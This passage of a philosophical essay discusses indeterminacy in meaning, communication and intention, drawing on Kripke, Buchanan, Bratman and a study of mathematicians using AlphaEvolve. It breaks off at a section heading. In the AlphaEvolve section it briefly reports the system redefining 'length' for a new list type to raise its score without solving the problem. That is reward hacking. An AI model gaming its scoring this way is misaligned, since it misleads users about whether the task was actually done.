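So far, every candidate has been a fact that we could describe without mentioning meaning. One might instead say that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic fact about a person, which doesn't consist in anything else. Kripke called this move "desperate". It posits a single state of a finite mind that somehow covers infinitely many sums, and that we know about without working it out. Crispin Wright (1984), in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*, also asked how there could be such a state.

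Boghossian (1989) replied in *The Rule-Following Considerations* that Kripke needs an argument against basic facts about meaning and doesn't supply one. Boghossian finds such facts plausible for thoughts but not for words. This would suit a Gricean, who explains what words mean by what speakers intend. But Boghossian also pointed out that the skeptic's argument applies to anything that has content. So saying that the manager *intended* a certain meaning doesn't answer the skeptic, who will ask what made it that intention and not a quus-like one. The Gricean has to treat the content of the manager's intention as basic too.

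Scott Soames objected to a different step in the argument, the claim that ordinary facts don't "determine" what you mean. "Determine" could mean that no one could match you in every physical and mental respect and yet mean quus. The skeptic gives us little reason to doubt that facts determine meaning in this sense. It could also mean that someone who knew all those facts could deduce what you mean by reasoning alone. Perhaps nobody could, but it isn't clear that anyone could deduce the truths of genetics from physics in that way either, and we don't conclude that there are no genes. Soames's objection works well against the claim that there is no fact about what you mean, though it doesn't explain how the fact comes about. Not everyone accepts that ordinary facts determine meaning even in the first sense. Boghossian has since used the problem about enormous numbers to argue that, if what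 we mean is determinate, non-semantic facts don't fix it.

Wittgenstein thought that the puzzle arises from mistakenly assuming that following a rule always involves interpreting it, because then each interpretation needs another. Most people who come to a signpost simply go where it points, as they have learned to do, and they can do this only because there is a regular custom of using signposts. He concluded that there must be "a way of grasping a rule which is not an *interpretation*". This seems true to experience, but it does not yet explain why 1002 is correct and 1004 is wrong.

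Ginsborg (2011), in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism About Rules*, tries to fill that gap. She imagines a child who has learned to count by twos from hearing other people do it. The child gets to 40 and says 42. If you ask her why she didn't say 43, she can't cite a rule, and she may not understand the question "What is 40 plus 2?" Still, she is quite sure that 42 comes next. Ginsborg calls this *primitive normativity*, a sense that a response fits what came before, which you can have without knowing a rule. A parrot trained to say "green" when it sees green things has the same kind of disposition as the child, but it doesn't take its response to be appropriate.

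On this view, you mean addition by "plus" if you are disposed to give the sum and, whenever you do, you take your answer to fit your earlier ones. If you forget to carry and say 115, that isn't the answer you are disposed to regard as fitting, so it makes sense to call it a mistake. Ginsborg assumes that the dispositional view can survive the objections about finitude and error, but Miller (2019) argues in *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity* that her response on finitude is inadequate. Another objection is that the strange child is just as sure that 43 comes next. Ginsborg answers that we don't really regard the two children as equals, and that merely imagining such a child gives us no reason to start. A determined skeptic won't accept this answer, but Ginsborg's view describes very well how people follow an order they understand.

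### What a community can supply

Kripke proposes a *skeptical solution* on Wittgenstein's behalf. He gives up the search for the fact and asks when we may say that someone means plus. We may say it when her answers agree with ours often enough and her mistakes are not bizarre. So we would not say that the pupil who writes 1004 after 1000 means what we do by "+2". These judgments are useful because, for example, someone buying five apples is helped by knowing which grocers count the same way.

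The solution may not escape the problem. A community's dispositions, like an individual's, are finite and include mistakes, and Wright thought that a community could do no better than one person at giving words an objective meaning. Boghossian's deeper objection is that the solution relies on a norm about when to say "She means plus". If there are no facts about what accords with a rule, there are none about what accords with this norm either. George Wilson therefore reads Kripke's Wittgenstein as keeping facts about meaning and rejecting only the idea that we fix a standard for each word in advance. On this reading, what we mean by a word "gets settled only over the course of time", though Miller has argued that the skeptic can challenge this picture too.

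### Clear instructions and unclear ones

Suppose all these replies fail and the skeptic is right. The manager now sends a second message, about as clear as an instruction can be: "Delete the file called budget-2019." The skeptic can still suggest that by "delete" she has always meant deleting files until this week and printing them from then on, and nothing in her past use or her mind will exclude it. His argument works as well against this message as against "Clear the old files out of the shared folder", so it can't explain why the assistant can act on the new message at once but has reason to hesitate over the half-finished proposal.

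Wittgenstein drew the distinction with two formulas. We say that y = x² determines a number y for a given x, and that y ≠ x² does not. If x is 3, the first gives 9, and the second allows anything except 9. A skeptic can reinterpret both formulas, but anyone who has learned to use them can see that they still differ in this way. For people with the usual training, "add 3" determines every step. Wittgenstein contrasted them with people who respond to the instruction with complete confidence, but each in a different way. The manager's instruction resembles y ≠ x² in that everyone can see it leaves the order of deletion open. But one competent assistant might confidently delete the proposal, and another might just as confidently keep it.

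A skeptic about all meaning therefore still needs a separate account of local indeterminacy, which will probably have to be about training and agreement. The skeptic's opponents need one too, because whatever they think fixes the meaning of "plus" need not settle whether the manager's instruction covers the proposal. If meaning is a basic state of mind, the manager need not have been in one that covered it. If Ginsborg is right, the manager will see deleting a ten-year-old duplicate as plainly what she asked for, but she may not see either deleting or keeping the proposal that way.

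Wright (2012) separates two easily confused questions: which rule someone is following, and what a rule she grasps requires in a new case. Kripke's skeptic asks the first question about every word, using candidate rules that no sane speaker would consider. The assistant has to ask it about "old", which has sensible candidates, such as "created years ago" and "unopened for months". Once he knows which standard the speaker had in mind, he can usually see what it requires, but she may not have had one in mind.

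An instruction can cover cases the speaker never thought about. In the "+2" case, the teacher never thought about 100036, but his order covered it. The manager never thought about most of the files in the folder either, and she certainly asked for some of those to be removed. So her instruction could have covered the proposal even though she never thought about it, and a theorist of local indeterminacy has to show that something else was missing too.

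Wittgenstein remarked that it would be almost more correct to say that every step in the series needs a new decision than that it needs a new intuition. But the teacher doesn't choose 1002 over 1004 in the way the manager decides about the proposal. He regards 1004 as a mistake, as would nearly anyone else who had learned to count by twos, so he can tell a pupil who writes it that he has misunderstood. If the assistant deletes the proposal, the manager may well be upset, but she can't tell him that he has misunderstood her.

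## Can listeners understand a speaker who meant no single thing?

If the manager can't tell her assistant that he misunderstood her about the proposal, he seems to have understood her instruction as well as anyone could. This is a difficulty for what the philosopher Ray Buchanan calls the *standard view* of communication. On that view, a speaker who asserts something means a proposition, a claim that is true or false depending on how the world is, and a hearer understands her only if he works out which proposition she meant. Grice's analysis fits this view well, because a speaker who intends her hearer to believe something, partly because he recognizes her intention, should have a particular belief in mind for him.

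On the standard view, a speaker's words don't have to spell out the proposition she means, as long as the context supplies what they leave out. Someone who says "Resnik and Passlof got married" can mean that they married each other, although the sentence would also be true if each had married someone else.

Buchanan's counterexample, from 2010, is a case where the context closes the gap only partly. Two students, Chet and Tim, are about to give their first party at a new apartment. They have bought several cases of imported beer, which they will serve from an ice-filled bucket with pirate decorations in the back yard. An hour before the party, Tim asks whether they are ready. Chet says that the strobe lights are up and adds, "Every beer is in the bucket." He is obviously not talking about every beer in the world, but he hasn't said which beer he is talking about, or which bucket. Buchanan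 (2024), in *Underspecification and Communication*, lists six *candidate contents*, precise claims that all fit what Chet said:

| | Every beer ... | is in the bucket ... |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | we bought at the bodega | in the backyard |
| P2 | we will serve at the party | with the pirate decorations |
| P3 | at the apartment | next to the hot tub |
| P4 | for our guests | filled with ice |
| P5 | we bought at the bodega | next to the hot tub |
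| P6 | at the apartment | in the backyard |

These are different claims. If there is an old can at the back of the fridge, P3 and P6 are false, while the other four may still be true.

Chet probably had none of the six in mind. Even if he did, he gave Tim no way to tell which one, and Tim could understand him perfectly well by thinking of another. Peet (2023), in *Collective Communicative Intentions in Context*, traces the problem to the common assumptions that it is irrational to intend something you can't reasonably expect to bring about, and that you can't intend something if you don't care whether it happens. Chet can't expect Tim to arrive at P1 in particular and doesn't care whether he does, so Chet doesn't intend him to. The same goes for the other five.

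Communication can succeed even when a speaker's words, context and intentions together don't single out one content. The philosopher Jeffrey King calls this *felicitous underspecification*. In his example, you are watching some surfers with a friend and say, "Those guys are good." You may not have settled whether you are talking about Abe, Bob, Cindy, Maria and Zeke, or about the first four and Sid, but your friend doesn't need to know. In other cases, underspecification makes communication fail. If a chemist stands in front of a row of test tubes and says, "Those test tubes contain hydrofluoric acid," without showing which ones she means, she has failed to tell her assistant something important.

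### Attempts to find the one thing Chet meant

If Chet had meant the conjunction of all six candidates, Tim would have to think of all six to understand him, but in fact one is enough. The can in the fridge would also make what Chet said false, even though it may have nothing to do with the party.

The disjunction, that at least one of the six is true, is by contrast too weak. It would be true if all the bodega beer was in the backyard bucket, even if the guests' other beer was still in the car. And Tim can understand Chet by thinking of P4 without considering the disjunction.

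Another suggestion is that Chet meant only that *those* bottles are in *that* bucket, since the candidate meanings normally pick out the same bottles. This won't work in the surfer case, where the candidates pick out different people. In a similar case from Peet, Chet and Tim work at a fast food restaurant. Two smartly dressed people come in and start sniffing the cutlery, along with a third who is dressed casually. "Health inspectors!" says Chet, and he and Tim leave by the back door. It doesn't matter to Chet whether Tim takes him to mean two of them or all three.

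Saying that Chet meant a single vague proposition doesn't solve the problem, because vagueness concerns borderline cases and the candidate propositions differ on clear ones. The can in the fridge is clearly at the apartment and may clearly not be for the guests. Buchanan thought that no appeal to vagueness could capture the speaker's "special kind of generality and indifference" (quoted in Hodgson 2018, *Meaning underdetermines what is said, therefore utterances express many propositions*).

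Buchanan also rejects the view that Chet meant one of the six propositions but that it is indeterminate which. To assert P1, Chet would have to intend to communicate it, and he definitely didn't. So "Chet meant P1" is false, and so is the same claim about each of the other five. Likewise, it is false that the manager meant the proposal to go and false that she meant it to stay.

The example refutes the claim that every successful assertion has one proposition that it is both necessary and sufficient for the hearer to grasp. It doesn't show that Tim can take Chet's words in any way he likes. If he thought Chet was talking about all the beer in Tibet, he would have misunderstood. Peet also accepts Alex Davies's point that the candidates will always all contain some coarser proposition, which Tim may well have to grasp.

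### Can speakers mean what they could not pick out?

Buchanan's argument assumes that a speaker can't mean one particular thing unless her intentions single it out. Stephen Schiffer had used the same idea in 1992 against a theory of how we talk about beliefs. Suppose Alice doesn't know that George Eliot and Mary Ann Evans were the same person. It may be true that Alice believes George Eliot was a man, but false that she believes Mary Ann Evans was. The theory holds that anyone who reports Alice's belief tacitly refers to a way of thinking about the author, and that the two reports refer to different ways of thinking.

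Schiffer objected that ordinary speakers don't mean any such thing. In *Is There a Meaning-Intention Problem?*, Rappaport (2017) divides this *meaning-intention problem* into three: speakers aren't aware of referring to ways of thinking, many of them lack the concept of a way of thinking, and their intentions don't single out one way of thinking over another. Only the third is a difficulty for Chet, who knows what beer is.

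Rappaport doubts the problem is real. People said "This book weighs five pounds" long before anyone knew that weight depends on the planet. They were talking about weight on Earth, so a speaker can say something that concerns a factor she has never heard of. According to the introduction to a 2017 issue of the Croatian Journal of Philosophy, Elmar Unnsteinsson also thinks Griceans should stop assuming that we have transparent access to our own attitudes.

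These points answer the first two parts of the problem well, but the third much less well. Nobody had to choose between Earth and Mars, because everyone was on Earth. Rappaport accepts that such examples work only when the whole community shares the hidden factor, and no such shared factor settles which beer Chet was talking about.

Another of Rappaport's arguments bears more directly on Chet. A man says "The book is covered with paint" about a copy of *War and Peace* on the dining room table, probably without a fuller description of the book in mind. If his thought is complete without one, his sentence may be complete too. This could be right about the book, but something has to exclude the beer in Tibet from Chet's thought. If that thought contains no further description, it is no more specific than his sentence and has the same gap.

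Schiffer came to believe that the problem affects nearly everything we say. In the main example of *Gricean Semantics and Vague Speaker-Meaning* (Schiffer 2017), Tom is reading in the park when a woman comes by calling for Billy. Tom says, "A boy was here a little while ago." He has certainly told her something. But if he meant a proposition, "here" must refer to some area, and Schiffer asks which area that is.

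Tom can't have referred to an area with exact boundaries. He had no such area in mind and saw no need for one. He also knew that the woman couldn't have worked out which of countless areas it was. And he had no way of thinking of one exact area that would distinguish it from others very slightly larger. An epistemicist might say that he still referred to one of them, and that nobody can know which. Schiffer finds it incredible that Tom could have meant something if neither he nor anyone else could possibly know that he meant it.

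The word "boy" doesn't supply an exact meaning either, because the age limit it implies changes from one use to the next. No single cutoff, such as 531,066,240,000 milliseconds (about sixteen years and ten months), fits every use. We can say that Mary married "a boy from Boston" who is twenty-seven, but we wouldn't say that a department with seven male professors has six men and a boy on its staff just because one of them is twenty-seven.

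Schiffer also allows, for the sake of argument, that some areas are vague in themselves, with fuzzy edges. This doesn't help Tom, because there would be countless fuzzy areas too, differing in ways he couldn't notice. Schiffer concludes that Tom meant no proposition, precise or vague. Since almost every utterance is vague, speakers almost never mean propositions. The same reasoning applies to the beliefs and intentions behind Tom's remark, so Griceans can't solve the problem by turning from words to thoughts.

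Schiffer, who helped build the Gricean program, writes in *Expression-Meaning and Vagueness* that he can't recall vagueness coming up once in twenty years of conversations with Grice and another colleague, Brian Loar.

Tom's remark can still be true. It is true if a five-year-old boy was three meters away eight minutes earlier, and false if the only person within a kilometer in the last two hours was a ninety-year-old woman. Schiffer accepts this, admits he has no full account of how it is possible, and calls the result a new paradox. If the argument works, it undermines a theory of what it is to tell someone something, not the ordinary judgment that Tom told the woman something.

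### Many contents, or none

Buchanan's first proposal was that speakers mean *restricted proposition types*. Chet's sentence provides a template with two blanks, roughly "Every beer that is ___ is in the bucket that is ___", and his intentions limit how Tim may fill them in. Chet intends Tim to arrive at some proposition of this type and doesn't mind which, so he can reasonably expect to fulfill that intention. The utterance has a "cloud" of contents instead of a single one.

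Kai von Fintel and Anthony Gillies hold a similar view of the word "might". Whether Passlof might have been a student of de Kooning depends on which information we use. The speaker may not have settled whether that is her own information or what she and her hearer know between them. Von Fintel and Gillies say she puts a cloud of propositions "into play", though she need not be in a position to assert every one of them.

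In his 2021 book on felicitous underspecification, King explains how a conversation can carry on when a context-dependent expression has no unique value. Like Buchanan, he thinks this can happen with almost any such expression. But he deliberately leaves open what the speaker has asserted in these cases.

Hodgson does answer that question, saying that Chet asserted all six candidates. This differs from asserting their conjunction, because Chet means each one separately and Tim understands him if Tim grasps at least one. On this account, Chet has a general intention that Tim think of one or more of the six. That intention puts Chet in a further state directed at each candidate, which isn't frustrated if Tim misses that particular one. Hodgson concedes that this further state is not strictly an intention, and argues for it by elimination. The argument relies on the Gricean premise that communication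 works by recognizing intentions, and is only as strong as that premise. Since Chet communicated successfully and no ordinary intention fits the case, Hodgson concludes that some other state must play the same role in communication.

By 2024, however, Buchanan had come to doubt that Chet asserted any one thing. He compares the case with Grice's example of a letter of recommendation in which a professor writes only that Jones is punctual and has excellent penmanship. The professor is clearly warning the reader about Jones, but he could have meant that Jones isn't bright, that Jones is a poor student, or that the program shouldn't admit him. Nobody has been seriously tempted to look for the one thing he truly meant, and Buchanan suggests that we treat Chet's case the same way.

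Hodgson and Buchanan agree about what would satisfy Chet and when Tim has understood him. Their disagreement about whether to say that Chet "meant" each of the candidates does not affect whether Tim understands him.

Groups provide a better test of these theories. Peet imagines plane crash survivors whose message on a beach begins "Everyone is stuck on this island." "Everyone" might mean everyone who survived the crash, everyone who made it to the life rafts, or everyone in the area. The survivors agreed on the words without discussing which they meant, and a passing pilot would understand them. If Buchanan's first proposal is right, each survivor probably has a slightly different proposition type in mind, so the group doesn't intend any one type.

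Combining the survivors' intentions doesn't solve this. If we count every reading that at least one survivor would accept, and one eccentric survivor would accept "Every member of the British Parliament is stuck on this island", then a pilot who took the message that way would have understood it, which is absurd. Counting only the readings that all their types have in common also fails, because overlapping intentions don't amount to a joint intention. Peet compares this to two robbers, one of whom intends to rob one of Fat Tony's businesses while the other intends to rob a local bank. Fat Tony owns exactly one local bank, and the robbers may well settle on it once they talk, but they don't yet have a joint intention to rob it.

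Peet proposes that speakers have clusters of *partial intentions*. In an example from Richard Holton, a tree has fallen across your driveway. You get out a crowbar, a chainsaw and a rope, and book a tree company in case they all fail. You aren't committed to any one method and will be happy with whichever works. Similarly, Chet partially intends to communicate each candidate and is satisfied if one is understood. A group partially intends to communicate a proposition when all its members do, so the survivors can share partial intentions to communicate the obvious readings.

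This keeps the idea that speakers mean propositions, and it handles the beach example well. It is less clear that Chet has all these partial intentions. Holton's example is convincing because each of your partial intentions explains something you do, such as phoning the tree company. Chet utters one sentence, and a partial intention to tell Tim about the *imported* beer doesn't explain anything he does. Hodgson's account requires less, since it may be enough that Chet would be content with whichever of these readings Tim arrived at.

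### Vagueness as indecision

MacFarlane, whose evidence about "tall" supported local indeterminacy, hopes to keep a single content for each assertion by revising the theory of what contents are. As Buchanan explains the theory, vagueness is indecision about how to use our words. For example, we have decided to call two millimeters of facial hair "stubble" and ten millimeters a "beard", but we haven't decided what to call five millimeters.

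MacFarlane borrows from Allan Gibbard the idea of a *hyperplan*, a plan that settles every choice anyone could ever face, including how to apply each word. Nobody has a hyperplan, but we can represent a person's unfinished plans by the set of all the hyperplans that are compatible with them. The content of an assertion is then a set of pairs, each made up of a way the world might be, *w*, and a hyperplan, *h*. "Richard is tall" has this content:

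{⟨*w*, *h*⟩ : Richard's height in *w* ≥ the threshold for "tall" set by *h*}

Suppose Richard could be 5'10" or 6'1", and the threshold for "tall" could be 5'9" or 6'0". Of the four combinations, "Richard is tall" rules out only the one in which he is 5'10" and the threshold is 6'0", so both heights and both thresholds remain possible. If we already know that he is 5'10", the remark amounts to a proposal to count people of that height as tall. If we have already agreed on a threshold of 6'0", we learn from it that he is 6'1".

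This is an attractive account of "tall", and MacFarlane thinks it covers every kind of underspecification, since a hyperplan also settles which beers count as "every beer". Buchanan objects that Chet's problem comes back. If we take the content directly from the sentence, it allows every possible plan for using "every beer", including one that counts the beers in Tibet, and Chet isn't that undecided. In Buchanan's own example, someone says "I should smoke", and the hearer offers a lighter and some dried catnip. The hearer wrongly leaves open what the speaker had already ruled out.

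There may instead be a content that matches Chet's state of mind exactly. But Tim couldn't be expected to find it, and he doesn't need to. Suppose Chet's plans cover all the beer in the apartment, while Tim, who wrongly believes that Chet keeps an emergency stash in the attic, leaves that stash out. Tim arrives at a slightly different content and still understands Chet.

MacFarlane could reply that the words supply the broad content and the assumptions the speaker and hearer share narrow it down. Buchanan answers with the example of a man at a company retreat who is eating terrible chili beside a colleague he can't stand. The man says, "I've had enough." From his words and what everyone knows, the others would reasonably conclude that he means the chili, but he means the colleague. Their conclusion doesn't determine what he intends, even though it is reasonable.

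MacFarlane accepts that understanding an assertion requires recognizing its exact content, and if it does, the objection succeeds. A defender could reply that Chet has the completely open plan as well as his more specific one. Buchanan sees little reason to believe this but doesn't claim to have settled the matter. MacFarlane may be right that vagueness is indecision even if he hasn't explained how Tim understands Chet.

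### From assertions to requests

The same analysis applies to requests if we ask which actions would satisfy each candidate. Suppose Chet had texted Tim earlier, "Put the beer in the bucket." There is one bucket, all the bottles from the store are for the guests, and two old cans are in the fridge.

| What Tim puts in | Every beer from the store | Every beer for the guests | Every beer in the apartment | Candidates satisfied |
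|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bottles and the cans | Yes | Yes | Yes | All |
| Only the bottles | Yes | Yes | No | Some |
| Only the cans | No | No | No | None |

Chet wants cold beer for his guests, so he will probably be happy with either of the first two actions. Satisfying one candidate can be enough to do what someone asked, just as grasping one can be enough to understand an assertion.

The manager's request is harder. Two of its candidates are "delete the files created years ago" and "delete the files that nobody has opened for months", and both require the assistant to leave all other files alone. Suppose her former colleague started the proposal four years ago and someone opened it last week. Deleting it satisfies the first candidate and violates the second, and keeping it does the reverse. Tim could play it safe by putting in all the beer, but no action satisfies both of the manager's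 candidates. Her words give the assistant, whether a person or an AI system, no rule for choosing between them.

When she spoke, she could be indifferent between the two standards because they agreed about nearly every file, but she may still care whether the proposal is deleted. Her instruction can be specific enough for the assistant to understand it and start work, but not specific enough once he gets to the proposal. Buchanan points out that a conversation can develop this way. "Some of the tall test tubes contain hydrofluoric acid" is a good warning even if the chemist has no cutoff for "tall" in mind. But if she then asks her assistant to label every tall tube, they will have to decide which tubes count as tall.

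## How much does an intention settle before the action begins?

Like the manager's instruction, people's intentions about their own future actions usually leave some points unsettled. The American philosopher Michael Bratman calls such intentions *partial plans* in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992). Someone with a partial plan has committed to an end and will fill in the details later.

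Bratman's theory begins with the difference between intending something and wanting it. In an example from his *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), a man wants to play basketball and finish a paper today, though he knows he can't do both. It isn't irrational for him to want both, but it would be irrational to *intend* both, because by his own beliefs he couldn't carry out both intentions. People can also settle on one of two options they find equally attractive, so an intention can settle a choice that their desires left open.

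Intentions also resist reconsideration. Suppose a man decides to go to the theater instead of a piano concert, then finds when he arrives that the tickets cost more than he expected, though he can afford them. If he reconsidered, he might choose the concert. But reconsidering would take time and could upset his other arrangements, so it may be reasonable just to buy the ticket. Davidson had compared an intention to an "interim report" on what seems best given what one now knows. Bratman thinks this comparison makes it easy to miss why people form intentions early. Deciding in advance would be of little use if people reopened every decision whenever they learned something.

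### Why people leave details out

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) presents an architecture for agents, human or robot, that have limited time to think and can't foresee everything. An agent without these limits could plan every detail in advance or work out the best action afresh at each moment. For a limited agent, the world may change while it thinks, and a highly detailed plan for the distant future will often be wasted effort. Such an agent might decide to pick up a book at the bookstore and leave open which route to take and whether to pay by Visa or MasterCard.

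She can't leave everything open indefinitely. Under Bratman's requirement of *means-end coherence*, she must fill in her plan at least as far as she believes is now necessary to carry it out. The route can wait until she leaves the house, but if the store requires a week's notice for orders, she has to order the book that far ahead.

Settling more in advance sometimes helps. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer studied *implementation intentions*, if-then plans for when, where and how to act. *Intentions* (Mylopoulos and Pacherie, 2019) reports ample evidence that people who form these plans are more likely to achieve their goals. But the expected cue may never come, or it may trigger the action when something unforeseen has made the action a bad idea.

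### One journey home

Bratman describes his own plan to fly back to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. The table extends his example slightly, to the moment when he hails a cab.

| What he does | What he had already settled |
|---|---|
| Decides to fly home on Sunday evening | Nothing yet about how to reach the airport |
| Thinks of taking the afternoon limo and rejects it | He is meeting an old friend that afternoon, so the limo is out |
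| Compares a cab with the bus and chooses the cab | He will leave after seeing his friend, by some means that gets him there on time |
| Raises his left arm for a cab at six | He will take a cab at six, but not which cab he will take or which arm he will raise |

He may not have thought about the limo until that moment, but his plans already excluded it. They allowed either the cab or the bus. To choose between them, he had to weigh speed and convenience against cost, and taking the bus would have carried out his original plan just as well.

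Bratman argues that someone can do a thing intentionally, such as raising his left arm, without his earlier intention having included it. A skilled basketball player taking a jump shot may know that he has to stop on his left foot, but he intends only the shot. If he has recently injured that foot and notices himself landing on it, we would probably say that he stopped on it intentionally, though his plan was no more detailed than before. Similarly, a marathon runner who knows that she will wear down her sneakers doesn't look for ways to wear them down, as she would if that were part of her plan.

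In *The phenomenology of action*, Pacherie (2008) distinguishes three levels of intention. A *distal intention* is a plan that someone can form long before acting, and it leaves many aspects of the action indeterminate. A *proximal intention* fits the plan to the situation she sees, as when she decides to reach for this cup now. A *motor intention* sets the details of the movement, such as the grip, which depends on whether she wants to drink from the cup or turn it upside down. All three remain active while she acts.

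The higher levels don't fully determine the lower ones. A person's intention to pick up a cup doesn't specify the angle of her hand or the force of her grip. Her motor system works these out from the cup's size, shape and position. Mylopoulos and Pacherie therefore prefer the view that an intention makes some movements more likely without selecting one.

The motor system can even do something that the person has decided against. In an experiment by Laure Pisella and colleagues, which Pacherie describes, people pointed at a green target. They had to follow the target if it jumped, but stop moving if it changed color. When it did both at once, people whose movements fell within a window of about 200 to 290 milliseconds very quickly redirected their hands to the new position instead of stopping. For this reason among others, some philosophers doubt that motor intentions are intentions at all.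 Brozzo, in *Motor Intentions*, argues that some of them violate constraints that intentions should meet. If Brozzo is right, even a completed action has many details that nobody ever intended. Most of these are left-open details, since the person will be happy with any grip that works.

### Two plans for one end

An intention can also be partial in a different sense. Peet used Holton's idea of partial intentions to explain how Chet could mean several things about the beer. In Holton's main example, your library books are badly overdue. You could return them on the way home from the department seminar, but you are likely to forget and cycle straight past the library. You could also renew them online, but you would need your laptop and a password that is on your desk at home. So you take both the books and the laptop to the seminar.

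You can't consistently intend both to return the books and to renew them, because doing one rules out the other. It also isn't enough to say that you intend to return *or* renew them, since that wouldn't explain why you need to pack for both. Holton concludes that you partially intend each. Archer replies in *Do We Need Partial Intentions?* that Holton has only described the kind of case a theory should explain, and that ordinary intentions to *try* to return the books and to *try* to renew them are enough to explain it.

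Archer's solution is simpler and seems to fit everything you do. On either account, though, you may have planned both routes in full detail. You don't know which one will work, whereas the traveler with a partial plan hasn't yet chosen a route.

### Plans and the river

In the 1980s many AI researchers assumed that a plan controls an action step by step, much as a program controls a computer. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued against this in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985). In her best-known example, which Buteau quotes in *Lessons from Lucy Suchman*, you are about to take a canoe through rapids, and you plan to keep left and pass between two rocks. The purpose of the plan is to put you in a good position to use your skills, but once you are in the current you have to respond to the water. In Suchman's view, people use plans as resources when they act, but plans do not determine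 what they do.

Bratman can accept most of this, since a plan that leaves open how to steer is a partial plan. The plan still settles something. If you go right, you have abandoned it, but if you find two channels on the left, you can take either and still be following it. Suchman's claim about instructions is more difficult. Because any situation can turn out to have features that nobody thought of, she thinks that fixing in advance what an instruction will amount to in practice is an intractable problem. That seems too strong for "Delete the file called budget-2019", but it describes the trouble with "old files" very well.

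### Deciding what the end is

A traveler heading home knows what would count as getting there and only has to choose how. In the early 1960s the philosopher Aurel Kolnai argued that people deliberate about their ends too. David Wiggins developed the point in the 1970s through a reading of Aristotle, who seems to say that we deliberate only about means. Wiggins thought Aristotle's phrase for means also covers what would *constitute* the end. Someone who wants an interesting holiday is usually trying to work out what would count as one for her, rather than what would cause one.

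Henry Richardson later described this more exactly as *specification*. To specify an end is to add details, such as where, when or how, so that whatever satisfies the new end also satisfies the old one. "A week of walking in Norway" specifies "an interesting holiday", if such a week would interest her. Buying a ferry ticket is a means to the holiday rather than a specification of it, because she could buy the ticket and still have no holiday.

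The distinction matters because a person can judge means by an end she already has. If she has a flight to catch and the bus is too slow, the bus is a bad choice. But if she wants an interesting holiday, a week in Norway and a week in Rome may both qualify, and her end doesn't favor either. Suppose the manager wants a tidy folder. She could specify that as a folder containing only live projects, so the proposal should go, or as one where people can easily find anything they might need, in which case it should probably stay. She won't find out which of these she wants by learning more about how to tidy folders.

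### Revealing an intention or creating one

Someone who fills in the details of a plan may be discovering what she intended all along or forming a new intention. A good argument that she is discovering it is that she can make mistakes. Suppose a holidaymaker turns down a beach resort at once because it isn't what she had in mind, then books a cruise and realizes by the second day that it isn't what she wanted either. If choosing the cruise had made it what she wanted, it is hard to see what she got wrong. One could say that she intended from the start to have a holiday that meets her standards, and that each choice is an attempt to discover what those standards require.

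The best argument that a decision creates a new intention, rather than revealing an earlier one, is that it changes what else the agent can consistently plan. In an example from Bratman and colleagues, an agent plans to spend all her cash at lunch and to buy a book later. These plans are consistent because she could pay for the book by card. If she then decides to pay for the book in cash, her plans conflict. Since they didn't conflict before that decision, she can't have intended to pay in cash all along.

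Both arguments seem right, but they are about different things. The holidaymaker discovers facts about her tastes, and the traveler discovers that his plans exclude the limo. Neither discovery amounts to an intention to go to Norway or to take the cab. If Norway and Rome satisfy her standards equally well, she also can't learn from those standards which one she intended. Even her tastes may not have existed before she was asked about them, since the way someone words a question can help create the preference they are asking about.

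### Problems that change as people solve them

Design researchers have described this process in practice. In *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), Donald Schön wrote about an architecture student who couldn't fit a school onto a sloping site. Her teacher imposed a somewhat arbitrary geometry on the slope to see what would follow, and a gallery she had treated as minor became a major part of the design. Schön called this a conversation with the situation, in which the designer redefines the problem while working on it. Kees Dorst and Nigel Cross (2001) asked nine experienced industrial designers to design a litter system for Dutch trains and recorded them thinking aloud. The designers' ideas for solutions changed their view of the problem, which led to further ideas, so they didn't finish defining the problem before they began solving it.

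In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues claim that something similar happens when mathematicians work with AI. They studied AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program to improve its score, sometimes for days. The user supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and a function that scores each attempt.

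The researchers, all from Google DeepMind, spent nine months developing an interface with experts inside the company, then gave it to 11 outside mathematicians for three months. Each participant had a 45-minute introduction, worked on problems of their own choosing, and gave an interview after about three or four weeks. The researchers also analyzed experiment logs and messages from a shared discussion channel. The participants ran more than 2,300 experiments, about 200 each, and published several papers on what they found.

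The researchers use *intentmaking* to mean discovering, framing and refining a problem specification by interacting with the system. They contrast it with ordinary coding tasks, where they think users largely know what they want and have to communicate it. In the earlier work inside the company, users typically began with a clear mathematical objective, such as packing as many unit spheres as possible around another one, but hadn't settled how to approach the problem or which constraints to set. Most of the outside mathematicians began with a short description that they expected to revise. One deliberately didn't think for long about what the system should do, because it seemed easier to correct its guess. Others pasted in a very detailed description.

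Much of what the study reports looks like people choosing how to reach a goal they already had. One participant wanted to slice every edge of a figure with as few flat cuts (hyperplanes) as possible. AlphaEvolve was making little progress because the score didn't show whether a failed attempt was close. The participant asked about partial scores, but warned that slicing 99% of the edges is very different from slicing them all. The team suggested a high penalty for missed edges. The participant had learned how to score the attempts, but still wanted all the edges sliced.

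Other revisions made explicit what a participant had taken for granted. In one experiment the system created a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it, which raised the score without solving the problem. A mathematician who closes that loophole is clarifying a goal she already had, much as Wittgenstein's teacher, who had never thought about 1004, could still say that the pupil had misunderstood. Another participant described learning how to specify the objective so that "it's actually what you want", which suggests that the participant had wanted it before being able to specify it.

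Bäuerle and colleagues have good evidence that experts start with partial plans and fill them in by experiment, but much weaker evidence that the experts' goals were unformed. The number of experiments can't settle this, because someone who knows exactly what she wants may also need 200 attempts to get it from a difficult machine. The study had no comparison group, and the interface encouraged people to start with a rough draft and revise it. Participants also faced no strict limits on computing costs, as the researchers acknowledge, so they had less reason to think a problem through before experimenting.

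A stronger study would ask each mathematician, before the first run and again at the end, which of several possible results would count as success. If they could rank the results at the start and kept to that ranking, they mostly needed help expressing a goal. If they couldn't rank them until they had seen some attempts, that would be better evidence for intentmaking and for training models to help users form intentions.

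## How precise are the meanings that speakers and listeners work with?

A speaker usually has a second or two to find her words, and her listener has about as long to understand them. Neither has time to refine a rough idea as a mathematician can over months of work on one problem. Psychologists have measured how much detail people work out in that time, but most of their experiments test listeners. A listener's vague idea of what someone meant doesn't show whether the speaker's own idea was vague.

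### Reading as closely as the task requires

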